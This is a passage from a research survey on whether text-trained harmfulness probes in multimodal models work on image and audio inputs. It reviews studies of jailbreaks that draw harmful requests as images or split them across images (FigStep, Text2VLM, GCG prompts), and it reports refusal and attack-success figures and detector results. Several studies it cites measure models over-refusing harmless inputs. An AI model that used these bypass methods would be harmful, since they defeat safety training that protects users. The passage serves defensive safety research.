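One result is hard to reconcile with the published settings. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 on audio with text, the settings table lists the stronger correction as 0.00. The gate selects that setting for 99% of these harmful inputs, so nearly all of them should pass through the model unchanged. Yet the reported attack success falls from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the table contains an error or something other than drift subtraction produced the improvement. The fixed-strength experiments are therefore better evidence that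 drift is a cause.

### From refusal to harmfulness

The refusal direction in *Safety Geometry Collapse* separates harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered. A harmfulness probe has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. CRS cannot measure that separation because its calculation includes no harmless requests.

*Safety Geometry Collapse* is good evidence about why models stop refusing, but it does not show that text-trained harmfulness probes fail on the same inputs. Suppose a model refuses one harmful spoken request and answers another. A good harmfulness probe might give both a score of +3, whether their refusal scores are close together or far apart. If drift pushes the refusal scores together, CRS falls but the probe still works. Conversely, harmless images could drift across the probe's threshold while refused and answered requests remain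 well separated.

Other work also supports treating harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for them in text models, and *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites this among several results in which a model's internal representations don't match its behaviour. *V-DEAL* (2026) also measured refusal, in six models that accept video. Harmful videos with benign questions scored higher on its refusal direction than benign typed questions, but usually lower than harmful typed ones. The refusal direction therefore picked up some of the harmful content in the videos, but a harmfulness probe might detect more or less of it.

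*MMAligner* (2026) concludes from results on four vision-language models that the safety mechanism inherited from text stays intact under multimodal inputs and only needs reactivating. If that is right, the models must retain some information about harm, because a mechanism that refused without it would also refuse harmless images. Guo and colleagues' self-rectification score fits this view. Used as a classifier, it separated harmful from benign inputs with 91.6% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and format.

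Those accuracies are much higher than the 65% that Zou and colleagues obtained by retraining on images, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to newer models. Guo and colleagues measured the response to an intervention, while Zou and colleagues read the hidden state without intervening. Guo and colleagues also took their harmful and benign calibration examples from different collections. They converted both to the same formats, but differences in subject or phrasing could still have helped the classifier.

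The score's direction comes from text, but the researchers used multimodal examples to choose the layer and threshold separately for each model and format, so this isn't frozen transfer either. The nine thresholds range from −0.14 to −8.01. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the threshold is −0.34 for images with text and −6.99 for audio with text, though the two are measured at different layers.

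## Comparisons of the same words typed and drawn as an image

Drawing a typed request as an image keeps the wording the same, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of the medium than comparing images with captions, as Zou and colleagues did. If a text-trained probe works on any kind of image, it should work on this kind.

A model treats a request drawn as an image like a typed one only if it reads the words, represents their meaning as it would for typed text, and then applies the same safety behaviour. A harmfulness probe needs only the first two steps. Nearly all the experiments measure the model's answers, though, and a difference at any of the three steps can change the answer.

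### Reading the letters

Current models read clean printed text well, but most answer less accurately when a question is shown as an image instead of typed. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 vision-language models on 1,500 questions in both forms. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, 1.6 for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, 2.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 11.7 for GPT-5.2 and 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT when the questions were images. InternVL3.5 lost 13.7 points despite having 241 billion parameters.

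Font and letter size also affect accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% when the questions were typed, 68.5% when they were drawn in 16-point Arial and 64.5% when they were drawn in a handwriting-style font. Accuracy was lowest with 9-point letters and generally highest with 32- to 48-point letters, but it stayed below the typed level at every size.

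Two studies disagree about whether fonts matter. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models and found that changing only the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found that colour and resolution affected performance but font did not. Sun and colleagues think the results differ because they measured accuracy, while the earlier study measured consistency between formats. Another likely reason is that van Sprang and colleagues counted only questions that the model had transcribed perfectly, which excludes most errors caused by illegible fonts.

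The gap varies a good deal between experiments, even for the same model. When the text was drawn as an image instead of typed, GPT-5.2's score fell from 83.2% to 70.2% on VISTA-Bench's knowledge questions without pictures, but only from 92.3% to 90.9% on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' tests. The gap can also reverse with real documents. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 53.3% of questions about scientific articles correctly from typed text and 70.8% from images of the original pages, perhaps because its training included many such pages.

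A probe's miss on tiny or handwritten text is weak evidence about whether the probe transfers from text to images, unless the researchers also check that the model could read the text.

### Correct reading, worse answers

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to weak perception. One way to check is to have the model transcribe the image, then give it the transcription as a typed question. If poor reading caused the wrong answers, the transcription would contain the same mistakes and accuracy would stay low.

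In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) ran this test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues ran it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Typed | Drawn | Own transcription, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 37.3% | 44.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 39.9% | 52.9% |
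| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| | InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Lau and colleagues split the total gap into a reading part and a remainder:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{typed}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{drawn}} = (\mathrm{acc}_{\text{typed}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{transcribed}}) + (\mathrm{acc}_{\text{transcribed}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{drawn}}).$$

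For Qwen3-VL-8B on MATH-500, the reading part is −0.9 points and the remainder is 5.5. The model reads the problem well enough to solve it, but solves it less often when working directly from the image. GPT-5.2's result on GSM8K shows that transcribing can itself introduce errors.

Lau and colleagues also point out that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to drawn problems followed a correct transcription, but most were bound to, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly. It got 27% of those 484 wrong, compared with about 24% of all the problems when they were typed. The transcription test is better evidence for the same conclusion.

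Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on GSM8K but less than 5 on MATH-500 when the problems were drawn as images. The difference is probably due to how much working the model wrote out. Lau and colleagues included an instruction to reason with every problem. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the same model's responses averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for drawn ones, so it mostly answered the drawn questions without any working. Sun and colleagues also classified 4,195 errors. Calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of errors on images and 11.1% on typed text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.

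They then trained the model to respond to drawn problems with its own correct solutions to the typed versions. Accuracy on drawn GSM8K problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. This version of the training changed only the language backbone, so the vision encoder's output must already have contained nearly everything the model needed to solve the problems.

TIGER, Lau and colleagues' training method, takes problems that a model solves when they are typed but fails when they are drawn as images, and rewards correct answers to the drawn versions. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on drawn MATH-500 problems from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems in typed form raised it to 79.3%, so most of the improvement carried over from text. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, typed training added only 0.2 points, compared with 6.5 for drawn training. The benefit of text training for image inputs therefore varies, even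 between related models.

Stronger models still show a gap. Lau and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions across Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.6-Flash.

Given these results, accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe could read. Qwen3-VL-8B could recover the full wording of a GSM8K problem and still fail because its answer was too brief.

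### Refusal of drawn requests

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* provides the most useful comparison of refusals, covering 472 harmful requests and ten models. In one condition, the user types the request. In another, an image contains the written request, and the typed instruction asks for detailed steps for the activity shown. In a third, the same kind of image accompanies an unrelated harmless question. The table shows how often each model refused.

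| Model | Typed request | Drawn request, instruction to give steps | Drawn request, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 10.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 19.4% |
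| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 32.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 11.7% |

Seven of the ten models refused drawn and typed requests at rates within five percentage points of each other. The other three refused drawn requests 12 to 18 points less often. The small differences in the seven models are more impressive because the researchers chose requests that models reliably refuse when typed, which left much more room for refusal rates to fall than to rise.

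The last column shows that drawn words can trigger refusal even when the user hasn't asked the model to act on them. Without an image, models refused the same harmless questions at most 6.1% of the time. Refusal also depends on context, since Qwen3.5-9B refused every drawn request when the instruction referred to the image but only 10.6% when the question was about something else. A harmfulness probe might give both inputs the same high score, and whether the second would be a false alarm depends on what the developer wants to block.

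*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) measured attack success instead. It tested 1,000 adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts in several attack styles, both as typed text and as images in 12 font sizes. Each image came with the typed instruction "Follow the instructions in the image". Typed prompts succeeded more often than images on all four models tested, even at the most effective font size. The success rates were 35.6% typed and 7.7% drawn on GPT-4o, 46.6% and 21.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85.0% and 75.5% on Mistral-Large-3, and 48.9% and 48.2% on Qwen3-VL-4B.

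These prompts, however, were jailbreaks designed to defeat safety training on typed text. Nearly a quarter came from GCG, a method that searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply. On GPT-4o, GCG prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when drawn. A string that depends on exact tokens may stop working when the model receives it as image patches. The results therefore don't show how drawing would affect a plain harmful question that the model refuses when typed.

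A second complication is that drawing a prompt also adds an image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, adding a blank canvas affected harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests when they were typed alone, and 63% when a blank canvas was added. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate rose from 54% to between 73% and 86%, depending on the size of the canvas. When the typed text was instead padded to the same token length, the rate was 47% to 54%, so longer input did not cause the increase.

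The canvas lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. The mere presence of an image could therefore explain some of the drop that Balakrishnan and colleagues saw on GPT-4o and Claude, although they tested different prompts and model versions. To separate this effect from that of drawing the words, an experiment needs a condition in which the user types the request and attaches a blank image.

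Most of the evidence that drawing text as an image weakens safety comes from older models and from attacks that change more than the medium. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved only the harmful phrases of a prompt into an image. Their software replaced each phrase with a placeholder such as "insert item 1 from the attached image" and drew the phrases as a numbered list. Refusals fell on all four models (two versions each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5), and considerably so on dangerous medical requests.

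The models also had trouble understanding the split prompts. They understood harmless questions nearly perfectly when these were typed, but noticeably less well when they were split. Downer and colleagues allowed for this by measuring refusals among the prompts the models had understood, and the refusal rate still fell. But the models had to fit the phrases back into the sentence before they could recognise the harm. Typing the numbered list below the same placeholders would have shown how much of the effect came from splitting the prompt and how much from the image.

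In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) sort responses into refusals, successful attacks and failures to follow the instruction. On FigStep, Llama 3.2 Vision had the lowest rate of full compliance, 4%, but 84% of its responses failed to do the task, so the low rate is hardly evidence of good safety. Models that read the text in the images accurately behaved very differently from one another. Qwen2.5-VL complied fully with 60% of the requests and InternVL2.5 with 22%. LLaVA-1.5, which couldn't transcribe the images, complied with 48%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the ability to read text in images makes models more resistant, but Qwen2.5-VL's result doesn't fit that explanation.

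The comparisons suggest that most current models refuse a plain request almost as often when it is drawn as an image as when it is typed, but that splitting or rewording the request can make them refuse much less often. Safety training differs enough between models that a developer would still have to measure the effect on each one.

### Hidden states of drawn words

Refusal rates can't show whether a request drawn as an image produces the same internal state as the same request typed. A model can refuse both requests even if their hidden states differ, or refuse only one even if the states are very similar. Only a few studies examine the model's internal states, and most of them did not use harmful text.

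Ren and colleagues examined a FigStep image, which contains harmful text. For each vector that LLaVA's projector produced from the image, they found the word or word piece whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity. The nearest tokens included "illegal", "method" and "organ", although LLaVA could not report the text in the image. The image vectors may therefore carry parts of the text's meaning before the backbone processes them.

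This is weak evidence because the demonstration uses one image. Its vectors form a 24×24 grid, and a reader who knows the prompt can easily pick out relevant words among the 576 matches. Counting how often such words appear for harmless drawn sentences would be more convincing.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used a different kind of vector. They measured the distance between each typed prompt and its image in two separate embedding models, which convert text and images into vectors for comparison:

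$$d(p, I) = \left\lVert \frac{e(I)}{\lVert e(I) \rVert} - \frac{e(p)}{\lVert e(p) \rVert} \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $e(p)$ is the embedding of the prompt and $e(I)$ is the embedding of its image. Across the 12 font sizes, attack success was higher where the average distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The paper concludes that this distance reliably predicts attack success.

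The correlation mostly reflects whether the letters are legible. At 6 pixels, the target models often can't read the prompt and the embedding models can't match it to the text, so the distance is large and attacks tend to fail. Without the 6- and 8-pixel images, the correlations recalculated from the published averages for JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, are about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL. The distance therefore doesn't consistently predict attack success once the text is readable. It is also measured in the embedding models rather than the target models, so it can't be used to determine where a request lies relative to a probe in any target model.

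Van Sprang and colleagues compared models' internal vectors for typed and drawn versions of ordinary questions. Matching pairs had more similar vectors than mismatched pairs, and models in which this gap was larger answered more consistently across formats. This suggests that the two versions share some of their representation. The correlation could also reflect general ability, because weak models make more errors, and those errors often differ between formats. Similarity between whole vectors is also a poor guide to a probe's score.

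Lau and colleagues came closer to testing a text-derived direction. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B typed problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and recorded the final token's hidden states across all layers. The main directions of difference between the two conditions define a "reasoning subspace". For a drawn problem with hidden state $h$, they then measured the share of its length that lies in that subspace,

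$$\mathrm{RSA}(h) = \frac{\lVert P h \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. The average was 0.315 before TIGER training and 0.377 afterwards. Higher values went with correct answers, with correlations of about 0.37 to 0.43. So a measurement built only from typed prompts did pick up something relevant in drawn ones, although easier problems might raise both the score and the accuracy.

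They also copied the trained model's representations of the image into the untrained model, which then solved 75.2% of the drawn problems, up from 70.9% and close to its 75.5% on typed ones. The way a model represents drawn words therefore affects how well it can use them, even when it can already transcribe them. However, the copied representations might contain some progress towards the solution as well as a better encoding of the problem.

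Research on images in general suggests that comparing typed and drawn words layer by layer would need care. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that image vectors entering the backbone look most like text vectors from later layers. Text vectors change quickly, and their cosine similarity to their starting point is often below 0.4 by the fourth layer, while image vectors change much less. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) similarly reports that image vectors have meaningful neighbours from the start, while text vectors acquire meaning gradually. A text-trained probe that reads or averages over the image positions in an early layer could therefore fail because the typed and drawn words are at different stages of processing.

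The gap between image and text vectors also depends on the model's architecture. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that the vectors gradually converge when the model places image tokens in its context, but stay apart when it injects visual features at separate layers. All three of these studies examined the image token positions, and the gap could be quite different at the last prompt position, which most probes use.

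No published study seems to have compared a model's hidden states, layer by layer, for the same harmful sentences typed and drawn as images. Guo and colleagues' modality drift is the nearest measurement for harmful requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of drawing the words. A direct test would present each sentence typed, typed with a blank image, and drawn, and would include harmless sentences in the same font and layout. Researchers could then test text-trained probes at every layer without retraining them, and report separate results for the drawings that the model transcribed correctly.

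## Comparisons in which the harm lies in the picture, not the words

When an attacker puts the text of a harmful request in an image, the model can still read the whole request. In other image inputs, the typed question is harmless by itself, and the harm comes from what the picture shows, either alone or combined with the question.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives a mild example from SIUO, a set of 167 image-text pairs in which neither part is unsafe alone. A user plans to eat "all of them" in 24 hours, live on TikTok, and asks for a slogan. The picture shows a huge number of burgers. To detect the danger, the model has to recognise the burgers and roughly how many there are, link "them" to the burgers, and infer that eating so many in a day could be seriously harmful. With a picture of three burgers, the same words would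 be harmless. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a slogan about 1,000 burgers in 24 hours, so it managed the first two steps, but its answer mentioned no risk.

These steps limit where a probe can find the harm. The picture usually comes before the question, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states at the image positions can't depend on the question. A probe that reads those positions might detect a gun, but it can't distinguish a question about the gun's history from one about using it. Only positions in or after the question can reflect both the picture and the question. The model might also not make the inference until it is writing its answer, after a probe on the prompt has produced its score.

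A typed version of the burger request might not trigger a text-trained probe either, because an eating challenge looks very different from AdvBench's requests for help with wrongdoing.

### Questions that give the picture away

Some benchmarks of harmful images also describe the danger in the typed question, so a text-trained probe could do well on them without using the picture. *VLSBench* introduced the term "visual safety information leakage" for this problem and measured it using Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe. Of the image-text pairs that the model flagged as unsafe in four older benchmarks, it also flagged over 97% when given only the text. On VLSafe, for example, it flagged 91.4% of all pairs with the picture, and 91.1% both with and without it. The four benchmarks included FigStep's SafeBench, presumably in a version that also types the question,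 because FigStep's usual typed instruction is harmless.

A classifier that ignored pictures would produce the same result, so this test is not conclusive. But a training experiment supports its conclusion. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples raised its rate of safe answers from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe, but only from 6.6% to 14.0% on VLSBench's pairs.

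The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions so that they no longer revealed what the picture showed. They then filtered out rewrites that were still harmful or had lost their original meaning. One of the resulting questions asks about getting fast results "with this equipment" and is paired with a picture of drugs and syringes.

Even without the leaks, VLSBench is an incomplete test of combined harm because all of its pairs are meant to be unsafe. A probe that reacted to any picture of drugs or weapons would score well on many of them. SIUO is stricter because both its pictures and its text are harmless on their own. A fair test would also pair each picture with a harmless question and each question with a harmless picture, to check that the probe flags only the dangerous combination.

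### One picture, two wordings

The main experiment in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* used 300 examples from MM-SafetyBench, each pairing the same generated picture with two typed versions of a request. One version names the harmful activity, while the other uses harmless wording and refers to the activity shown in the picture.

The paper ran both versions through Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B and projected the hidden states onto two axes, a technique from the jailbreak detector HiddenDetect. The refusal axis represents the model's tendency to refuse, and the semantic axis represents meaning unrelated to refusal. At layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 30 of Gemma-3-12B, the two versions were close together on the semantic axis but clearly separated on the refusal axis, where the explicit wording scored higher. The paper shows this separation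 in scatter plots but doesn't give its size.

This is good evidence that explicit wording raises the refusal signal, but much weaker evidence that the model understands both versions equally well. Two inputs can be close on one axis and still differ in thousands of other dimensions. The semantic axis also excludes refusal by design, and a refusal axis can partly measure harmfulness. So if the model missed the danger in the second version, the score could be lower on the refusal axis but unchanged on the semantic axis.

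A control that pairs the harmless wording with a harmless picture would show whether the risky picture raised the refusal score at all. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) suggests that pictures can raise it, since the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B's late layers was higher for harmful pictures and dropped when the harmful object was not shown.

The cross-modal drift researchers attribute the weaker refusal signal to attention. They used LatentLens, which matches image vectors to text with a similar meaning, to find the parts of each picture associated with harm. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, harmful typed words received 16.2% of the attention on text, while harmful parts of risky pictures received 3.0% of the attention on the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable. One word in a ten-token question is 10% of the text, but an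 object covering 15 of 500 image tokens is only 3% of the image. The model may therefore be giving the object about as much attention as its size would suggest.

### Using typed refusals to steer image inputs

The same researchers developed a defence called safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT). It starts with harmful typed requests that the model refused and risky image-text requests that it answered. As in Arditi and colleagues' work, the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at each layer $l$ and position $p$ gives a candidate direction, here pointing from the answered pairs to the refused requests. The researchers add each candidate to the model's hidden states and measure the change in a refusal score $R$, the log-odds that the answer's first token begins a refusal. They keep the candidate with the largest value of

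$$G_{l,p} = \Delta R_{\text{risky}} - \Delta R_{\text{benign}},$$

where each $\Delta R$ is the average increase over a set of inputs. This favours directions that increase refusal of risky pairs more than refusal of ordinary questions about pictures. The most selective directions came from just before the layers most closely tied to refusal, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B.

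They then tune the chosen direction $v_0$ while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The tuned direction $v$ minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \lambda_1 \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\big[E(x;v_0)-E(x;v)\big]_+ + \lambda_2 \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[E(x;v)\big] \\
&+ \lambda_3 \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\big[R(x;v_0)-R(x;v)\big]_+ + \lambda_4 \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_x \,\Vert\, P_{x,v})\big].
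\end{aligned}$$

Here $E(x;v)$ is the relative change in a later hidden state when the method adds $v$, and $[a]_+$ is $a$ when $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The KL term measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The first and third terms preserve the direction's effect on risky inputs, while the other two reduce its effect on ordinary ones. Tuning used 300 VLSBench pairs and 217 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general vision-language ability.

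The table shows unsafe response rates before and after SRT. HoliSafe is another benchmark that sorts pairs by which part is unsafe.

| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe, both parts harmless | HoliSafe, only picture unsafe | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 56.7% → 19.4% | 92.5% → 64.5% | 28.6% → 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 82.2% → 21.6% | 96.7% → 64.6% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
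| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% → 41.3% | 79.5% → 13.4% | 92.2% → 59.0% | 43.0% → 19.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% → 31.1% | 91.1% → 21.9% | 99.8% → 90.7% | 42.8% → 1.4% |

The HoliSafe rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so they can count a useful warning as unsafe. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so extra refusals alone don't explain the improvement. The model's score on MME, a general vision benchmark, barely changed, from 2,390 to 2,389.

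SRT lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate on VLSBench from 34.1% to 1.5%, but its tuning data included some VLSBench pairs. A version tuned on SIUO instead still lowered the rate to 3.2%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that overlap.

SRT's direction depends on risky image-text pairs as well as typed requests, so it is not frozen transfer. SRT also changes the model's behaviour without classifying the input. Its success therefore doesn't show that a text-trained probe would detect the same pairs. The direction affects risky inputs more than ordinary ones, which suggests that the model's later layers respond to some difference between them. That difference could be harm, or it could be the subjects or picture styles of the two datasets.

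### Missing meaning or missing refusal

A model that answers a dangerous image-text request may not have represented the harmful meaning, or may have represented it without linking it to refusal. In the first case, a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe should both give low scores, and a detector retrained on image-text pairs should fail unless it can rely on risky objects. In the second case, the refusal probe should still give a low score, but a harmfulness probe could give a high one. A text-trained probe might miss the harm if the model represents inferred danger along a different direction from the one the probe learned. The low refusal scores in the wording experiment fit both explanations.

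The drift study also examined 200 unsafe answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without recognising what it meant for safety. The researchers conclude that the model perceives the risk but connects it only weakly to its safety decision.

The 63% is ambiguous, however, because recognising an object is only the first step towards judging a request harmful. In one example, a user asked how to swap the components of "this mechanical item", and the model identified a pistol. It advised treating the gun as loaded, then gave general tips for the swap. The model clearly associated the gun with danger, but this doesn't show that it considered the request harmful.

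*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them directly whether a picture and text were unsafe together, so the models did not need to refuse. It used 8,187 pairs, each combining a real photograph with text. Human annotators had rated each picture, text and combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models were about 90% accurate when all three ratings were unsafe, but only about 20–55% accurate when the picture and text were each safe but the combination was unsafe.

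This is fairly strong evidence that models often fail to form the harmful meaning, or at least can't report it. In 34% of the errors on the full benchmark, the model had judged the picture and text correctly separately but not together.

Some models had information that they didn't use by default. GPT-4o's F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 45.8% to 54.4% when Palaskar and colleagues instructed it to assess the picture, the text and then the combination. With the same instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 rose from 42.3% to 51.4%, but the scores of Gemini-1.5, Gemini-2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly changed. A probe that reads the prompt before any such reasoning could miss harm that the model would detect if instructed to check for it.

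More capable models also struggle to detect harm that arises from combining harmless parts. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on groups of images that are harmless individually but unsafe together. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71% of the unsafe groups, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 64% and GPT-5.4 detected 59%, all with false-positive rates of about 10%. These results are only indirect evidence about pictures paired with typed questions, because the test paired images with other images.

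Removing the picture removes only some of the difficulty. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to merge each picture and question into a single typed sentence with the same intent. Of the 13 models compared this way, 12 responded safely more often to the typed version, by between 0.2 percentage points (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 13.8. The exception, MiniCPM-4.5, did 4.7 points better with pictures. Going by the published scores, models responded safely to only about 40–70% of the typed versions. *MSTS* (2025) also found that two models gave unsafe answers more often to image-text prompts than to typed equivalents.

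The typed versions in *CSR-Bench* may exaggerate the effect of the picture, because merging the picture and the words can state a connection that the model would otherwise have to infer. But the small gap for Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that its main difficulty on this benchmark is judging indirect risk, with or without a picture. So if a text-trained probe misses such a request, the cause may be a weakness it already had on text.

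The best evidence that a model can represent combined harm without linking it to refusal comes from models trained to refuse such requests. *Compositional Unalignment* reports that directions fitted to image-text pairs separated combined harm from harmless inputs almost perfectly but did not control refusal. The test set had only 80 examples, and even random directions achieved an AUROC of about 0.68, so the two groups were partly separable along directions that had not been fitted to detect harm. Because the fitted directions were trained on image-text pairs, the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on text would detect combined harm.

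## Benchmark tests of detectors on image and audio jailbreaks

The most direct way to test whether a text-trained probe works on images or speech is to run it on them without retraining it or changing the threshold set on text. Tests of four recent detectors come close to this, but in each case the developers either used images or recordings to build the detector or scored something other than the request.

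*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't train a classifier, but it uses harmful image-text prompts to choose the words that define its direction and the layers where that direction is read. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trains one small neural network on image-query pairs and another on synthesised speech. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares each new input with about 65,000 labelled examples, some text-only and some with images. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeProbing, which uses a threshold chosen on text but scores the model's reply.

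OmniGuard and SALLIE are therefore retrained detectors, and their success wouldn't show that a text-trained probe transfers.

### A direction made of words

HiddenDetect uses the model's unembedding matrix $U$, which turns a hidden state into one score for each vocabulary entry. Models normally apply this matrix after the last layer to choose the next token. Jiang and colleagues apply it at every layer to the hidden state at the last prompt position, to see which words score highest.

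They first collected the words that appeared most often when models refused harmful image-text prompts. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, added any that were related to refusal, and repeated this until they found few new ones. The final list $R$ has 20 entries. If $r$ is a vector with a one for each listed entry and zeros elsewhere, the score at layer $l$ is

$$F_l = \frac{(U h_l) \cdot r}{\lVert U h_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} = \frac{h_l \cdot \sum_{v \in R} u_v}{\sqrt{20}\, \lVert U h_l \rVert},$$

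where $u_v$ is the row of $U$ for entry $v$. The numerator on the right is a projection onto a fixed direction, so HiddenDetect works much like a linear probe whose direction comes from the backbone's own vocabulary. A list drawn from typed prompts would probably contain many of the same words. This makes HiddenDetect the closest of the four to a text-trained probe.

However, the direction mixes refusal with harmfulness, so a high score could reflect either. The list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", which begin refusals, and "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly", which describe the request.

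To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues averaged $F_l$ over six unsafe and six safe prompts, four of which had images in each group. They kept the range from the first to the last layer at which the gap between the two averages was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this was layers 16 to 29. The detector's score for a prompt is the area under its $F_l$ curve over the chosen range from $a$ to $b$:

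$$s = \sum_{l=a}^{b-1} \frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2}.$$

One of the six unsafe prompts is an empty numbered list like FigStep's, and two more resemble the MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with drawn words. HiddenDetect's settings therefore already reflected the formats of both image test sets.

The paper reports AUROC for FigStep jailbreaks presented as typed text and as images. The last two columns below are rough estimates of what those values mean for a filter, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

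| Model | AUROC, typed | AUROC, image | Detected at 1% false positives, typed | Detected at 1% false positives, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 | 68% | 19% |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 | 22% | 10% |

With a drop from 0.976 to 0.846, a filter with few false alarms would go from catching most of the attacks to catching about a fifth of them.

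The medium probably accounts for only part of this drop, because the harmless examples also changed. Jiang and colleagues wrote 300 harmless queries for the typed test, half of them in FigStep's step-by-step style, but used MM-Vet's ordinary questions about pictures for the image test. The gap was smaller in a separate experiment that paired both forms of FigStep with MM-Vet, where the AUROC was 0.925 for typed text and 0.830 for images. In that experiment, however, the typed attacks also differed from the harmless examples in having no image. Every other detector they tested on LLaVA also scored lower on the image form, by 0.06 to 0.08, so the test sets may explain some of the difference.

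The choice of harmless examples can affect detection scores as much as the medium. On XSTest, a set of text prompts that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.868 on LLaVA, 0.834 on CogVLM and 0.762 on Qwen-VL, close to its results on FigStep images. On MM-SafetyBench's image attacks, it reached 0.997, 0.991 and 0.910, higher than on the text version of FigStep, so images are not always harder for this detector.

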